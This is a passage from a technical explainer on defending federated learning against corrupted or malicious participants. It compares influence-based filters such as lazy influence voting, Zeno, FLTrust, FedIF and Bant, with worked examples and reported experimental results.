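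| Trial on C's batch, from w = 20 | Fraction of the way to 40 | New w | Influence according to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, learning rate 0.01 | 2% | 20.4 | +0.6 |
| One step, learning rate 0.125 | 25% | 25 | −15 |
| One step, learning rate 0.25 | 50% | 30 | −80 |
| Training until convergence | 100% | 40 | −360 |

The second row reproduces retraining because the fraction equals C's share of the data. In general, if the old model is at the minimum for the other data and every loss has the same curvature λ, then k steps have the same effect as retraining with a batch that makes up a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k of all the data. The number of steps in the trial therefore determines how much weight the batch gets relative to what the model has already learned. Training to convergence gives the batch all the weight, so the other participants' data no longer affects the result.

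If the test loss is convex, a batch that helps at one weight also helps at every smaller weight. Under the same assumptions, a trial that gives a batch less than its true share of weight never rejects one that retraining would show to be helpful, but it may accept a harmful one, as in the first row. A trial that gives a batch too much weight may reject a helpful one. Short trials should therefore lower recall in detecting harmful batches, and long trials should lower precision.

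The curvature of a neural network's loss differs from one direction to another, so no single step size gives the batch the right weight in every direction. Rokvic and colleagues reduce this problem in their image experiments by having contributors train only the last layer, which has 7,690 parameters for CIFAR-10. The usual classification loss is convex in those parameters when the other layers are fixed, so the quadratic approximation suits their filter better than it would suit a trial on the whole network.

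### The starting model

In the one-parameter example, the same batch helps from θ = 0 but does harm from θ = 1, so its effect depends on the current model. At θ = 1 the test loss is at its minimum, so the test gradient is zero and so is the first-order term. One step moves θ to 1.15 and raises the test loss from zero to 0.011.

Corrupted labels can have this effect too. If 90% of the images in a batch have random labels spread evenly over ten classes, about 19% of the images have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only 9% of the images in a class. An untrained model could still improve a little from such a batch, but a model that already classifies most images correctly would become less confident in its correct predictions. This is a reason to train an initial model on trusted data before filtering. In Rokvic and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the server has 600 trusted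 images for this warm-up.

The value of useful data also changes during training. Wang and colleagues found that general text made a relatively large contribution early in GPT-2's training, regardless of the target task, while text close to the target task dominated later. A filtering decision made only when a participant joins could therefore become outdated. Rokvic and colleagues describe periodic evaluation during training as the most resource-intensive way to use their filter, but also the one that should give the best results.

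It is uncertain how long a judgment based on influence scores stays valid. Schioppa and colleagues took a partly trained network, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training with everything else the same, including the order of the examples. They repeated this for 32 training examples and compared the resulting loss changes on 16 test examples with the influence scores computed at the start. For BERT, a language model, the scores predicted the changes well for a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For an image network, the correlation started lower and also declined. The gap between the parameters of the runs with and without the reduced weight had grown exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over the steps taken.

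These results support using short trials but also limit what one can conclude from them. Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general. A trial update measures this short-term effect directly. In a deep network, a positive score is therefore good evidence that the batch helps the current model, but much weaker evidence that it will improve the finished model. However, Schioppa and colleagues changed the weight of single examples, and the effect of a whole corrupted batch may last longer.

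### When the sign is enough

A filter only accepts or rejects each batch, so Rokvic and colleagues argue that it needs only the sign of the influence. They define "lazy influence" as the sign of the change in test loss after a few epochs of local training. Discarding the size loses little in the bus example, where the influence of C's batch ranged from −15 to −360 across the trials that correctly rejected it. The size would be a poor basis for payment because it depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, but the sign was right in every trial except the one with the tiny step.

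Rokvic and colleagues compared the signs of lazy and exact influence for several batch sizes. They found that a batch needs a minimum amount of data for the method to work, and that adding more data beyond that made the sign only marginally more reliable.

Near convergence, every batch can raise the test loss and so get a negative score, even an honest one. At θ = 1 in the one-parameter example, one step on an honest batch with its optimum at 1.05 raises the test loss by 0.0000125. One step on the bad batch raises it by 0.011, which is 900 times as much. A fixed threshold of zero would reject every batch in this situation, so a filter has to compare batches with one another.

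Something similar happened in experiments with logistic regression, in which Rokvic and colleagues rejected every batch whose total score was below zero. On a dataset of bank records with two classes of very unequal size, the filter without privacy noise had a recall of 100%. But its precision was 10% when 10% of the batches were corrupted and 30% when 30% were, so it rejected practically every batch. With 30% corrupted, exact influence had a precision of 44% and a recall of 91%. Rokvic and colleagues describe their approximation as more aggressive than exact influence. In their image experiments, they instead divide the batches into two groups by score and place the threshold between the groups.

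Overfitting leads to the same mistake. A batch of 100 images is small for a layer with 7,690 parameters, and a long trial can fit the peculiarities of those images and make the model worse on all others. If an honest participant has only pictures of dogs, enough training on them will produce a model that labels everything a dog. The model's test loss will rise even though every label in the participant's data is correct. Rokvic and colleagues give two reasons for not training the trial model fully, which are overfitting and the amount of computation required.

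The optimiser can also change the sign of the estimated influence. Many networks train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Suppose the test gradient is (1, −2) and the batch gradient is (10, 1). Their dot product is 8, so a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the test loss. Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, so the dot product becomes proportional to 1 − 2 = −1 and the step raises the test loss. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) therefore replaces the batch gradient in the first-order term with Adam's rescaled step.

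Correcting a gradient score for Adam is hard. When Schioppa and colleagues rescaled the gradients in TracIn to account for Adam, the scores for BERT predicted loss changes less accurately than before. A trial update needs no correction if the participant uses the same optimiser for the trial as for ordinary training.

### Choosing the epochs and the learning rate

Rokvic and colleagues tried different combinations of these two settings on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They found that the combination affected the balance between recall and accuracy (the share of all batches that the filter judges correctly). By default, they use three epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 for both collections. They use 20 epochs at the same rate for a small two-layer network, without pretraining, that recognises human activities from smartphone data.

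A very small learning rate gives a batch almost no weight, so a corrupted batch can pass the filter, as C's did at a learning rate of 0.01. The noise that contributors add for privacy may also hide the effect of so little training. Rokvic and colleagues name a poor gradient from the optimiser as the main limitation of their method.

No single combination of settings suits every federation, since on both image collections the settings with the best recall for IID data differed from those for non-IID data. In a real federation, nobody knows which batches are corrupted, so the server can't choose settings by measuring recall. A server with warm-up data could scramble some of the labels and tune the filter on those, but this would help only if the real faults resembled the artificial ones.

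To estimate Shapley values faster, *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) replaced full training with a single pass through the data, one point at a time, and recorded how each point changed the model's performance. The single pass worked best with higher learning rates than ordinary training over several epochs. The resulting scores gave results similar to those of the paper's slower sampling method and better than those of leave-one-out.

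### How much time it saves

In *Lazy But Effective*, Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2025) timed lazy influence against exact influence on ResNet-18, an image network with about 12 million parameters. They first trained a model on 9,900 points. To find the exact influence of a new batch of 100, they trained another model from scratch on all 10,000 points and compared the two models' losses on 100 test points. For the exact method, they counted only the time to train and evaluate the second model. Lazy influence was between 40 and 500 times faster, depending on how strictly they defined convergence for the exact method.

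This range is plausible if time is proportional to the number of examples processed. Each trial in the simulations runs for 20 epochs on a batch of 100, so it processes 2,000 examples, while a single epoch on the full set processes 10,000. A 40-fold difference in time therefore corresponds to 8 epochs of retraining, and a 500-fold difference to 100. If the full set had a million points, each epoch of retraining would take 100 times as long, but the trial would take the same amount of time.

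The comparison leaves out the inverse-Hessian formula, which for a network of this size was too slow and needed too much memory on the machines used. It also measures only computation, although the contributor still has to send a trial update to whoever holds the test data. The paper uses the scores to group participants with similar data, not to filter out bad batches, so its speed-up doesn't show how well the scores detect corruption.

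## How does a server score updates with a small test set of its own?

A server that holds some test data can score the updates it already receives by measuring each returned model's loss on that data before averaging. This requires no extra training or messages. Because the server scores and averages the same update, a participant cannot submit an honest model for scoring and a false one for averaging.

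The server must do without secure aggregation and obtain test data that suit the task. Experiments have used test sets of ten to several thousand examples.

### Zeno: ranking updates by the loss after one step

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, designed their method for distributed training, in which each machine sends one gradient per step. For a gradient u, current parameters x and learning rate γ, the score is

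score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here f is the average loss on a few test examples, ‖u‖ is the length of the gradient, and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms are the influence of a single step. The server ranks the m gradients by score, discards the b lowest and averages the rest.

In the bus example, the size penalty moves C from first place to last. From w = 10, with a learning rate of 0.25 and test rides of 19 and 23 minutes, one step on A's data lowers the test loss by 72, one on B's by 90.75 and one on C's by 105. Without the penalty, C would rank first because its long rides pull the model upwards fastest, even though the finished model is better without C. But C's gradient is also the largest, at −60, compared with −16 for A and −22 for B. With ρ = 0.02, the scores become 66.9 for A, 81.1 for B and 33 for C. The penalty would lower the score of an honest participant with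 unusual data just as much if their gradient were as large.

A later method, from *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026), gives the penalty a clearer meaning. It scores an update u by ∇L(test)·u − (Lγ/2)‖u‖², where L is an upper bound on the curvature of the test loss. By the Taylor expansion, the test loss falls by at least γ times this score, so a positive score guarantees that the step lowers the test loss.

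Because Zeno ranks the updates, it still works near convergence, where every update may raise the test loss. But the server has to set b at least as high as the number of bad updates, which it doesn't know, and it discards b updates every round, even when all of them are clean. If participants' data differ, the error bound of Xie and colleagues contains a term proportional to b/m, which further training does not remove.

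In the Zeno experiments, 20 machines trained a network on CIFAR-10, and the faulty ones replaced each label l with 9 − l. The server scored gradients on four images. It drew the images after the gradients had arrived, so that nobody could tailor a gradient to them. With 8 faulty machines, Zeno did about as well as Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. With 12, it did much better than Krum, the median or the mean. Even a single test image worked, probably because the server ranks the gradients again at every step, so one wrong ranking does little harm. A filter that decides only once whether to admit a participant could not rely on four images.

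The theory also seemed to allow a test set of a single image, but *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the loss on the test sample as an unbiased estimate of the new model's true loss. But the server used that sample to choose the gradients that produced the new model, so the sample makes the model look better than it is.

Xie and colleagues also assume that the server can sample from the whole data distribution and has access to all the data, even when the machines hold different data. This fits their example of an organisation that spreads its own data over volunteers' computers, but federated learning would be unnecessary if the server already had everyone's data.

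### FLTrust: comparing directions

In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains the current model on a small clean dataset as if it were a participant. This gives a server update g₀. The weight of participant i's update g_i is its cosine similarity to g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

weight_i = max(0, g_i·g₀ / (‖g_i‖ ‖g₀‖))

The server then shrinks or stretches every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

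new update = Σ weight_i × (‖g₀‖/‖g_i‖) × g_i / Σ weight_i

The server's own update sets the direction and the length for comparison but does not enter the average.

If the server and clients each take a single gradient step, g₀ is the test gradient times a negative constant, and g_i·g₀ is proportional to the first-order term of one-step influence. An update therefore gets a weight of zero exactly when that term is zero or negative. Once the updates all have the same length, the positive weights are proportional to the updates' first-order influence. FLTrust limits the length of the step instead of computing the curvature term, which would show whether a step goes too far.

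Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, and 100 clean images at the server. On CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data, FLTrust had an error rate of 18% both without an attack and when the malicious participants flipped labels. Label flipping did limited harm even without a defence, raising the error rate of plain averaging from 16% to 21%. Under the same attack, the median had an error rate of 45% and Krum 56%. Falsified updates did much more damage. One such attack raised the error rate of plain averaging to 81%, compared with 20% for FLTrust.

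They also tested the method on handwritten digits with one part removed at a time. When they let negative cosines count, the error rate rose from 5% to 28% without any attack and to about 90% under attack. Without the rescaling, the method failed when attackers multiplied a backdoored update by the number of participants. Training on the server's 100 images alone gave an error rate of 21%, so most of the improvement from 21% to 5% came from the participants' data.

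### FedIF: adding up influence over rounds

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, adapted TracIn to score whole participants. Their method, FedIF, replaces the gradient of a training example with the update that a participant sends. In each round the server samples some participants, collects their trained models w_i, and takes these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the test loss at the current model w.
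2. It calculates each sampled participant's round influence, Φ_i = [(w − w_i)/‖w − w_i‖]·∇L(test).
3. It rescales these values so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest 1: Ψ_i = (Φ_i − min Φ)/(max Φ − min Φ).
4. It updates a running score, Ω_i = (1 − γ) × old Ω_i + γΨ_i. Here γ is a smoothing constant, not a learning rate. Scores start at zero, and participants outside the sample keep theirs.
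5. It averages the returned models with weights proportional to Ω_i.

Dividing by the length of the update in step 2 protects the score against random noise. A long random vector can have a large dot product with the test gradient by chance, but the angle between them is almost always close to 90 degrees. Since every update is compared with the same test gradient, the ranking within a round matches FLTrust's whenever FLTrust's server takes a single gradient step on the same data.

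Step 3 discards the sign, so the best participant in a round scores 1 even if its update raises the test loss, and the worst scores 0 even if all are honest. If 70 of 100 participants are corrupted and the server samples 10 per round, about 2% of rounds will include only corrupted participants, and one of them will still score 1.

With the smoothing in step 4, a bad round reduces a participant's weight but does not exclude the participant. With γ = 0.3, the value used for CIFAR-10, a participant that comes last keeps 70% of its old score. Smoothing also favours participants that the server has sampled often. A newcomer has a score of 0.3 after a perfect first round, less than the 0.33 of a participant that scored 0.5 in each of three rounds.

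Unlike FLTrust, step 5 averages the models without rescaling them. In the bus example, suppose A and B have trained the model to w = 20, where the test loss is 5, and all three participants now take one step. Assume also that Zeno discards one update and uses a size penalty of zero, and that FedIF is in its first round.

| Participant | Returned w | Zeno: fall in test loss | FLTrust: weight and rescaled step | FedIF: score in the round |
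|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20.5 | +0.75 | 1, step of +0.5 | 1 |
| C | 30 | −80 | 1, step of +0.5 | 1 |
| New model | | 19.75 | 20.5 | 25.25 |

Only Zeno rejects C. FLTrust accepts C's direction but cuts its step from 10 minutes to half a minute, and FedIF accepts the whole step, which raises the test loss to 22. The example exaggerates the problem because its model has only one parameter, which can only move up or down. In a neural network, harmful updates usually differ from helpful ones in direction as well as size.

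### FedIF's results

Tang and colleagues simulated 100 participants with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, a milder skew than the α = 0.1 used in the lazy influence experiments. The server sampled a tenth of the participants in each of 100 rounds. Its test set was 2,000 images, 20% of the standard test set. The comparison includes AFedSV, which weights participants by approximate Shapley values. The table gives final CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

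| Corrupted participants | Corruption | Plain averaging | Krum | AFedSV | FedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.5 | 47.4 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 50–60% of labels wrong | 54.0 | 28.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| 50% | 70–80% of labels wrong | 45.9 | 30.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| 70% | 70–80% of labels wrong | 44.3 | 26.3 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| 50% | Strong random noise in updates | 40.2 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
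| 70% | 70–80% adversarial images | 56.0 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 55.0 |

When half the participants were corrupted and 70–80% of their labels were wrong, plain averaging lost 16.6 points of accuracy and FedIF lost 8.4, so the weighting prevented about half the loss. FedIF beat AFedSV by 0.6 points in that setting, which is close to the variation between runs. Its three-point lead with fewer wrong labels is more convincing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, AFedSV was ahead in several settings, once by 87.3% to 85.9%. Overall, the two methods are about equally accurate.

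AFedSV takes much longer than FedIF to score updates. To approximate Shapley values, AFedSV's server averages many different subsets of the returned models and tests each average, which took 92 seconds per round on CIFAR-10. FedIF's server computed one test gradient and ten dot products in 0.18 seconds. Over 100 rounds, scoring would take about two and a half hours with AFedSV and 18 seconds with FedIF. Neither method requires extra training from participants.

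Krum is a weak baseline in this setting. It keeps only one participant's model per round, so it scores 15 points lower even on clean data. Xie and colleagues note that it needs more than 2b + 2 updates to withstand b bad ones. With ten sampled participants it can therefore withstand three, but here five or more are corrupted in a typical round. Tang and colleagues describe FLTrust but leave it out of their experiments, although it would have been a more informative comparison because its score is so similar to theirs.

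Tang and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much the loss can rise in one round. The bound includes a term that multiplies each participant's weight by the squared size of the noise in its update. The bound is smaller for FedIF than for plain averaging if FedIF gives noisier participants lower weights. Tang and colleagues assume this without deriving it, so the theory adds little and the case for FedIF depends on the experiments.

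### Why adversarial images pass

FedIF did not protect against adversarial images, whose pixels are changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. The corrupted participants generated new ones in each round by projected gradient descent, which adjusts an image in small steps while keeping it close to the original. With 70% of participants corrupted and 70–80% of their images altered, FedIF ended a point below plain averaging.

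Tang and colleagues attribute this to the score's reliance on direction. Training on the altered images moves the model in much the same direction as training on clean ones, so these updates align with the test gradient and get high weights. The limited damage may also have contributed. Plain averaging lost 6.5 points with the adversarial images, compared with 18 for the same proportion of wrong labels, so any score based on test loss had a smaller difference to detect. AFedSV, which measures the loss of averaged models directly, gained only one point over plain averaging.

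### Choosing a cut-off without knowing how many updates are bad

Zeno requires a rough estimate of how many updates to discard. The method in *Bant* avoids this by weighting each update by how much one step using it lowers the test loss. It excludes updates that raise the loss from that round, and if every update raises it, the model doesn't change. Like FedIF, the method carries part of each weight over from earlier rounds, since an honest client's update can raise the loss by chance.

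*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the scores to set the cut-off. The server measures the test loss of every returned model, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group with a standard clustering algorithm, and averages the models in the low-loss group. All the models in a round start from the same point, so ranking them by loss is the same as ranking them by how much several steps of training lowered the loss. The method is very close to lazy influence with the server as the only tester.

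In the experiments, ten participants had IID data, and five of them turned malicious after 15 of the 50 rounds. With flipped labels on handwritten digits, clustering kept the accuracy at 98.4%, while plain averaging fell to 36.7% and Krum to 48.7%. Krum failed because the five updates with flipped labels resembled one another, so a corrupted update's closest neighbours could all be corrupted too. Clustering did not noticeably reduce accuracy when every participant was honest. IID data made that test favourable, however, because it hardly mattered which honest models the server dropped. The algorithm always forms two groups, and with non-IID data the high-loss group might consist of honest participants with unusual examples.

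### How many test examples are enough?

Kritharakis and colleagues give a simple argument for why the size of the test set matters. Let δ be the largest gap, for any model, between the loss on the server's test set and the true loss. Suppose the server keeps only the returned model with the lowest test loss. That loss cannot exceed the average test loss of the honest models. Both of these test losses are within δ of the corresponding true losses, so the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest average. This bound holds for any number of attackers, as long as at least one participant is honest, and a larger test set tightens it by making δ smaller.

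The error bound for FLTrust grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. For a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters and a test set of 100 images, the bound guarantees very little.

Small test sets have worked much better in practice than the bounds suggest. Cao and colleagues tried 50 to 500 images of digits and found 100 sufficient, with only slight gains beyond that. Xie, Su and Mi (2026), in *Beyond Non-IID*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped substantially with 10 examples but came close to its best level with 50. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tries 2,000 to 6,000 images from 100 classes, or 20 to 60 per class. For comparing test sets across datasets, the number of examples per class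 is probably a better guide than the total.

A small test set can also do harm that accuracy doesn't show. *FUSE* (2026), another method for screening updates, compared servers with 5 and 50 clean images per class. Accuracy under the worst of four attacks differed by at most 1.5 points, but the share of honest updates wrongly rejected fell from 3.2% with 5 images to 0.9% with 50. A smaller test set may therefore harm the excluded participants more than the model.

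### Test sets that do not match the participants' data

A skewed test set increases error more than a small one does. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the server's 100 CIFAR-10 images from a single class. The table shows FLTrust's error rate in percent.

| Share of test images from one class | No attack | Flipped labels | Falsified updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18 | 18 | 20 |
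| 40% | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| 60% | 21 | 24 | 63 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

At 80% skew, the method had an error rate of 90% even without an attacker, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With that much skew, the server's own update mostly trains the model to predict the favoured class, and participants whose updates do the same get the highest weights. How much skew the method can tolerate depends on the model and the task. For logistic regression on smartphone sensor data, the error rate without an attack was still only 7% at 80% skew.

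Differences in image quality may matter less than differences in class proportions. In *FUSE*, participants' photographs were rotated, recoloured or degraded while the server's stayed clean, and the server wrongly rejected only 1.4–2.0% of honest updates. The paper does not claim that this tolerance extends to other kinds of mismatch.

Sometimes the mismatch is intentional. Xie, Su and Mi consider a server that trains a model for its own users, whose data differ from the participants' data. In each round, the server averages all the returned models, removes one participant from the average at a time, and measures how much the loss on its own examples rises. This is leave-one-out influence for a single round, without retraining. With 20 participants and strongly skewed data (α = 0.1), selecting participants by this score gave 92.8% accuracy on the server's target data, compared with 68.3%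 for random selection. With mild skew (α = 2), the two were nearly equal, at 85.5% and 85.1%. A low score means that a participant's data are of little use to this server, but the data may still be clean.

If the server has no suitable data, it can look for a public dataset. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model on electrocardiograms from five hospitals to detect heart abnormalities, and used 100 recordings from a public collection as the test set. In the harder trials, three of the five hospitals were malicious. The table gives the finished model's F1 score for diagnosing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and doesn't measure the filter's decisions.

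| Method | No attack | Flipped labels | Random updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

With a test set of 100 outside recordings, Bant worked, and FLTrust worked against flipped labels but failed against random updates. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute that failure to a reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust withstood 90% malicious participants in Cao and colleagues' digit experiments. Each group invented one of the competing methods, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that public data can work.

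Other proposals change who holds the test data. Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, score updates within groups of participants before combining the groups, so one test set does not have to represent everyone. *FL-OA* (2026) describes an earlier design in which an outside auditor holds the data, and notes that an auditor's data can differ from the participants' data, as a server's can. Having other participants test the updates would use data from inside the federation.

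A server could use synthetic test data instead of collecting real data, but there is little evidence that this works. *SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) describes a trust score that includes each model's loss on a synthetic dataset, but its experiments used an ordinary dataset with similar features, so they don't show whether synthetic data would work. When 48% of the 20 participants flipped the labels of one class of handwritten digits, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 84.4% for plain averaging. Training lasted three rounds and used IID data. The score also rewards large updates, which Zeno penalizes, so an attacker could raise its score by making its update larger.

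### Filtering for federated language models

This kind of scoring is harder for language models because their updates are very large and text has no short list of classes that a small test set could cover. *FedDDF* (2025) filters the training text itself during federated training, using a method called perplexity-based influence scoring. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The filter made training 1.12 to 2.04 times faster than the baseline and improved the model's overall performance.

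These figures measure efficiency and do not show that the filter catches corrupted text. Perplexity also does not measure a text's effect on test loss. A garbled page and a well-written page on a rare subject can both have high perplexity, though only the garbled page would harm the model. When Koh and Liang searched for mislabelled emails, influence was a better guide than each email's own loss, which is closer to perplexity.

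Compression could make scores based on dot products practical for large models. Shestakov and colleagues have each participant multiply its gradient by a random matrix and send the much shorter result. The server applies the same matrix to its test gradient. With high probability, the dot product of the two short vectors differs from the original by at most ε times the product of the gradients' lengths. The number of values each short vector needs grows with 1/ε² but does not depend on the size of the model. If honest updates have a cosine of only 0.02 with the test gradient, ε must be below 0.02, so the short vectors still need many thousands of values.

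The random matrix can take too much memory. For ResNet-18, halving the gradient's size with an ordinary random matrix would take about 37 terabytes, while a structured version that works layer by layer takes 70 megabytes. Shestakov and colleagues suggest the same layer-by-layer approach for language models. Stronger compression lengthens training, because their convergence guarantee then requires smaller steps.

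## How do participants score each other's batches?

In the lazy influence filter, each participant briefly trains the current model on its own batch and sends the result to all the others. Each of them measures whether it lowers the loss on their own test data, which they do not share, and sends the server a vote for or against the batch. The server adds up the votes and rejects the batches with low totals.

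Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings presented the filter at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning Using Influence Approximation*. Their longer paper from the same year gives the settings and the rule for the threshold. *LIA* (Rokvic, Danassis and colleagues, 2024), published at the IEEE Big Data conference, presents the final version. The 2025 follow-up, *Lazy But Effective*, adapts the scores to group participants with similar data. Rokvic's thesis, also from 2025, covers both filtering and grouping.

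### From the warm-up model to the vote

In the longer 2022 paper, screening a batch takes six steps:

1. The server trains an initial model, θ₀, on its warm-up data, about 1% of the dataset, and sends it to every participant.
2. The contributor, A, freezes all layers except the last and trains that layer on its batch of 100 points for a few epochs. The result is the trial model θ_A.
3. A sends the trial update to every other participant.
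4. Each tester, B, measures the loss of θ₀ and of θ_A on its private test set of 50 points.
5. B sends the server +1 if the trial model has the lower loss and −1 if it has the higher loss. B sometimes replaces this vote with a random one for privacy.
6. The server adds up the votes on A's batch and compares the total with a threshold.

Without the privacy noise, the formulas are:

vote of B on A = sign( Σ [L(z, θ₀) − L(z, θ_A)] ), summed over the points z in B's test set

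total for A = sum of the votes on A by all other participants

With 100 participants, everyone contributes one batch and votes on 99 others, so a total lies between −99 and +99.

The bus example shows how the votes work. Suppose six participants receive a warm-up model that predicts 16 minutes. One of them contributes 100 rides with a mean length of 22 minutes. Two gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.25 move the prediction to 19 and then to 20.5. If the contributor's clock had wrongly added ten minutes to every ride, the mean would be 32 and the trial would end at 28. The other five participants each test both versions on two rides of their own:

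| Tester's rides (minutes) | Loss at 16 | Loss at 20.5 (correct clock) | Vote | Loss at 28 (faulty clock) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 23 | 29 | 4.25 | +1 | 53 | −1 |
| 18, 20 | 10 | 3.25 | +1 | 82 | −1 |
| 20, 22 | 26 | 1.25 | +1 | 50 | −1 |
| 15, 17 | 1 | 21.25 | −1 | 145 | −1 |
| 40, 44 | 680 | 466.25 | +1 | 200 | +1 |
| Total | | | +3 | | −3 |

The votes favour the correct batch and go against the faulty one, although one tester disagrees with the majority each time.

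### Signs instead of magnitudes

If the testers reported the size of the change in loss instead of voting, the faulty batch would pass. It raises the first four testers' average losses by a total of 264 but lowers that of the fifth, who rides in the rush hour, by 480, for a net improvement of 216. With votes, no tester can change a total by more than 2, however extreme its data. Each vote is also a single bit, which is easy to disguise with random noise.

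The drawback is that a small harm to many testers outweighs a large benefit to a few. Suppose the contributor had correctly recorded rush-hour rides with a mean of 42 minutes. The trial would end at 35.5 and lower the fifth tester's loss from 680 to about 46, but the other four would vote against it. The total would be −3, the same as for the faulty clock.

In the 2025 follow-up, Rokvic and colleagues keep the difference in loss instead of reducing it to a vote. Each participant can choose its own partners without a server, so it has to rank the others using only its own measurements. The scores worked well when the participants fell into clear groups. When the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were divided among five groups of participants, grouping by score gave 86% accuracy, the same as using the correct groups.

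The groups were harder to exploit when each participant also had a 50% chance of receiving a class from outside its group. In that setting, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 82.1%, compared with 84.7% when participants trained alone, though the gap is smaller than the variation in the results.

### Training only the last layer

The network in the 2022 image experiments is a Vision Transformer with about 85 million parameters. Its last layer converts 768 features of an image into scores for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which takes 7,690 parameters, or 0.009% of the total. Assuming four bytes per parameter, sending only this layer reduces each trial update from about 340 megabytes to about 31 kilobytes. It also reduces the effect of the noise the contributor adds for privacy. For 100 classes, the last layer has ten times as many parameters, still less than 0.1% of the network.

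This saving depends on the frozen layers already producing useful features. If a hospital has a new type of scanner and the frozen layers represent its images poorly, training only the last layer on them may improve the model very little. The same images might be very useful for training the whole network, but the trial cannot measure that benefit.

### Keeping the test data private

Participants may want to keep their test data private because it is sensitive or because they hope to earn money from it. Secrecy also protects the filter. A contributor who knew that a tester's rides lasted 19 and 23 minutes could submit only 21-minute rides and be sure of that tester's vote. When 99 test sets are secret, the contributor has to offer a batch that helps most of them.

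Nobody checks the test data, however. A participant with wrong labels in its training batch probably has them in its test set too, and this can reverse its votes. Confident predictions give a high loss on random labels, so the participant would tend to vote against clean batches, which make the model more confident, and for corrupted batches, which make it less confident.

The totals can still separate clean batches from corrupted ones when a fair number of participants vote wrongly. Suppose 30 of 100 participants are corrupted and always vote the wrong way, while the other 70 always vote correctly. A clean batch gets 69 votes for and 30 against, a total of +39. A corrupted batch gets 29 for and 70 against, a total of −41, which is 80 votes lower.

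### Where the threshold falls

The 2022 paper sets the threshold with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *Efficient Privacy Preserving Distributed K-Means for Non-IID Data* describes how k-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. The algorithm repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. The lazy influence server runs k-means with two centres on the vote totals and places the threshold halfway between the two centres.

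For example, if 70 clean batches average +80 and 30 corrupted ones average −40, the threshold is +20. A batch with 57 votes for and 42 against has a total of +15 and fails, although most testers supported it. K-means assigns every total to the nearer centre, so the server rejects exactly the lower group.

A fixed threshold of zero would have worked fairly well on the 2022 paper's votes before the privacy noise was added, because clean batches scored close to the maximum and most of the corrupted ones scored below zero. But k-means moves the threshold with the totals, so the better batches can still pass when training nears convergence and all the totals may be negative.

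When nobody has submitted bad data, the server will still reject some honest participants, because k-means with two centres returns two groups unless every total is the same. If the totals follow a bell curve, the best split is at the mean and the server rejects about half of the participants. With a mean of +85, a batch that 91 testers supported and 8 opposed would have a total of +83 and fail. The rejected participants would mostly be those whose data are least useful to the majority, such as the hospital with rare cases.

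Rare corruption can have a similar result. Suppose 98 honest totals follow a bell curve around +80, with a standard deviation of 8, and two mildly corrupted batches score +41. K-means looks for the two groups with the smallest total squared distance from their centres. Here that means splitting the honest group at about +78, which rejects about 39 honest batches along with the two corrupted ones. Depending on where its centres start, the algorithm can also settle on the better split, with only the two corrupted batches in the lower group. Rokvic and colleagues corrupted 30% of the batches in their 2022 image experiments, so there were always two real groups.

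A server could check whether the groups are distinct before rejecting any batches. If the totals follow a single bell curve, splitting them at the mean accounts for 64% of their variance. In the example with centres at +80 and −40, the split would account for about 98% if each group had a standard deviation of 8. A rule that rejects batches only when this share is above, say, 90% would usually reject nothing from an honest federation. It would also accept the two mildly corrupted batches of the previous example, where the split accounts for only about 54%. The check does not show whether a distinct lower group is corrupted or just has unusual data.

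The 2025 follow-up still uses k-means with two centres when participants choose their own partners. This is less risky there because a participant in one person's lower group can still join others with similar data. When the server forms the groups, Rokvic and colleagues instead use OPTICS, which finds dense regions without needing the number of groups in advance. A filter could use a similar algorithm, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to reject.

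### Messages and computation

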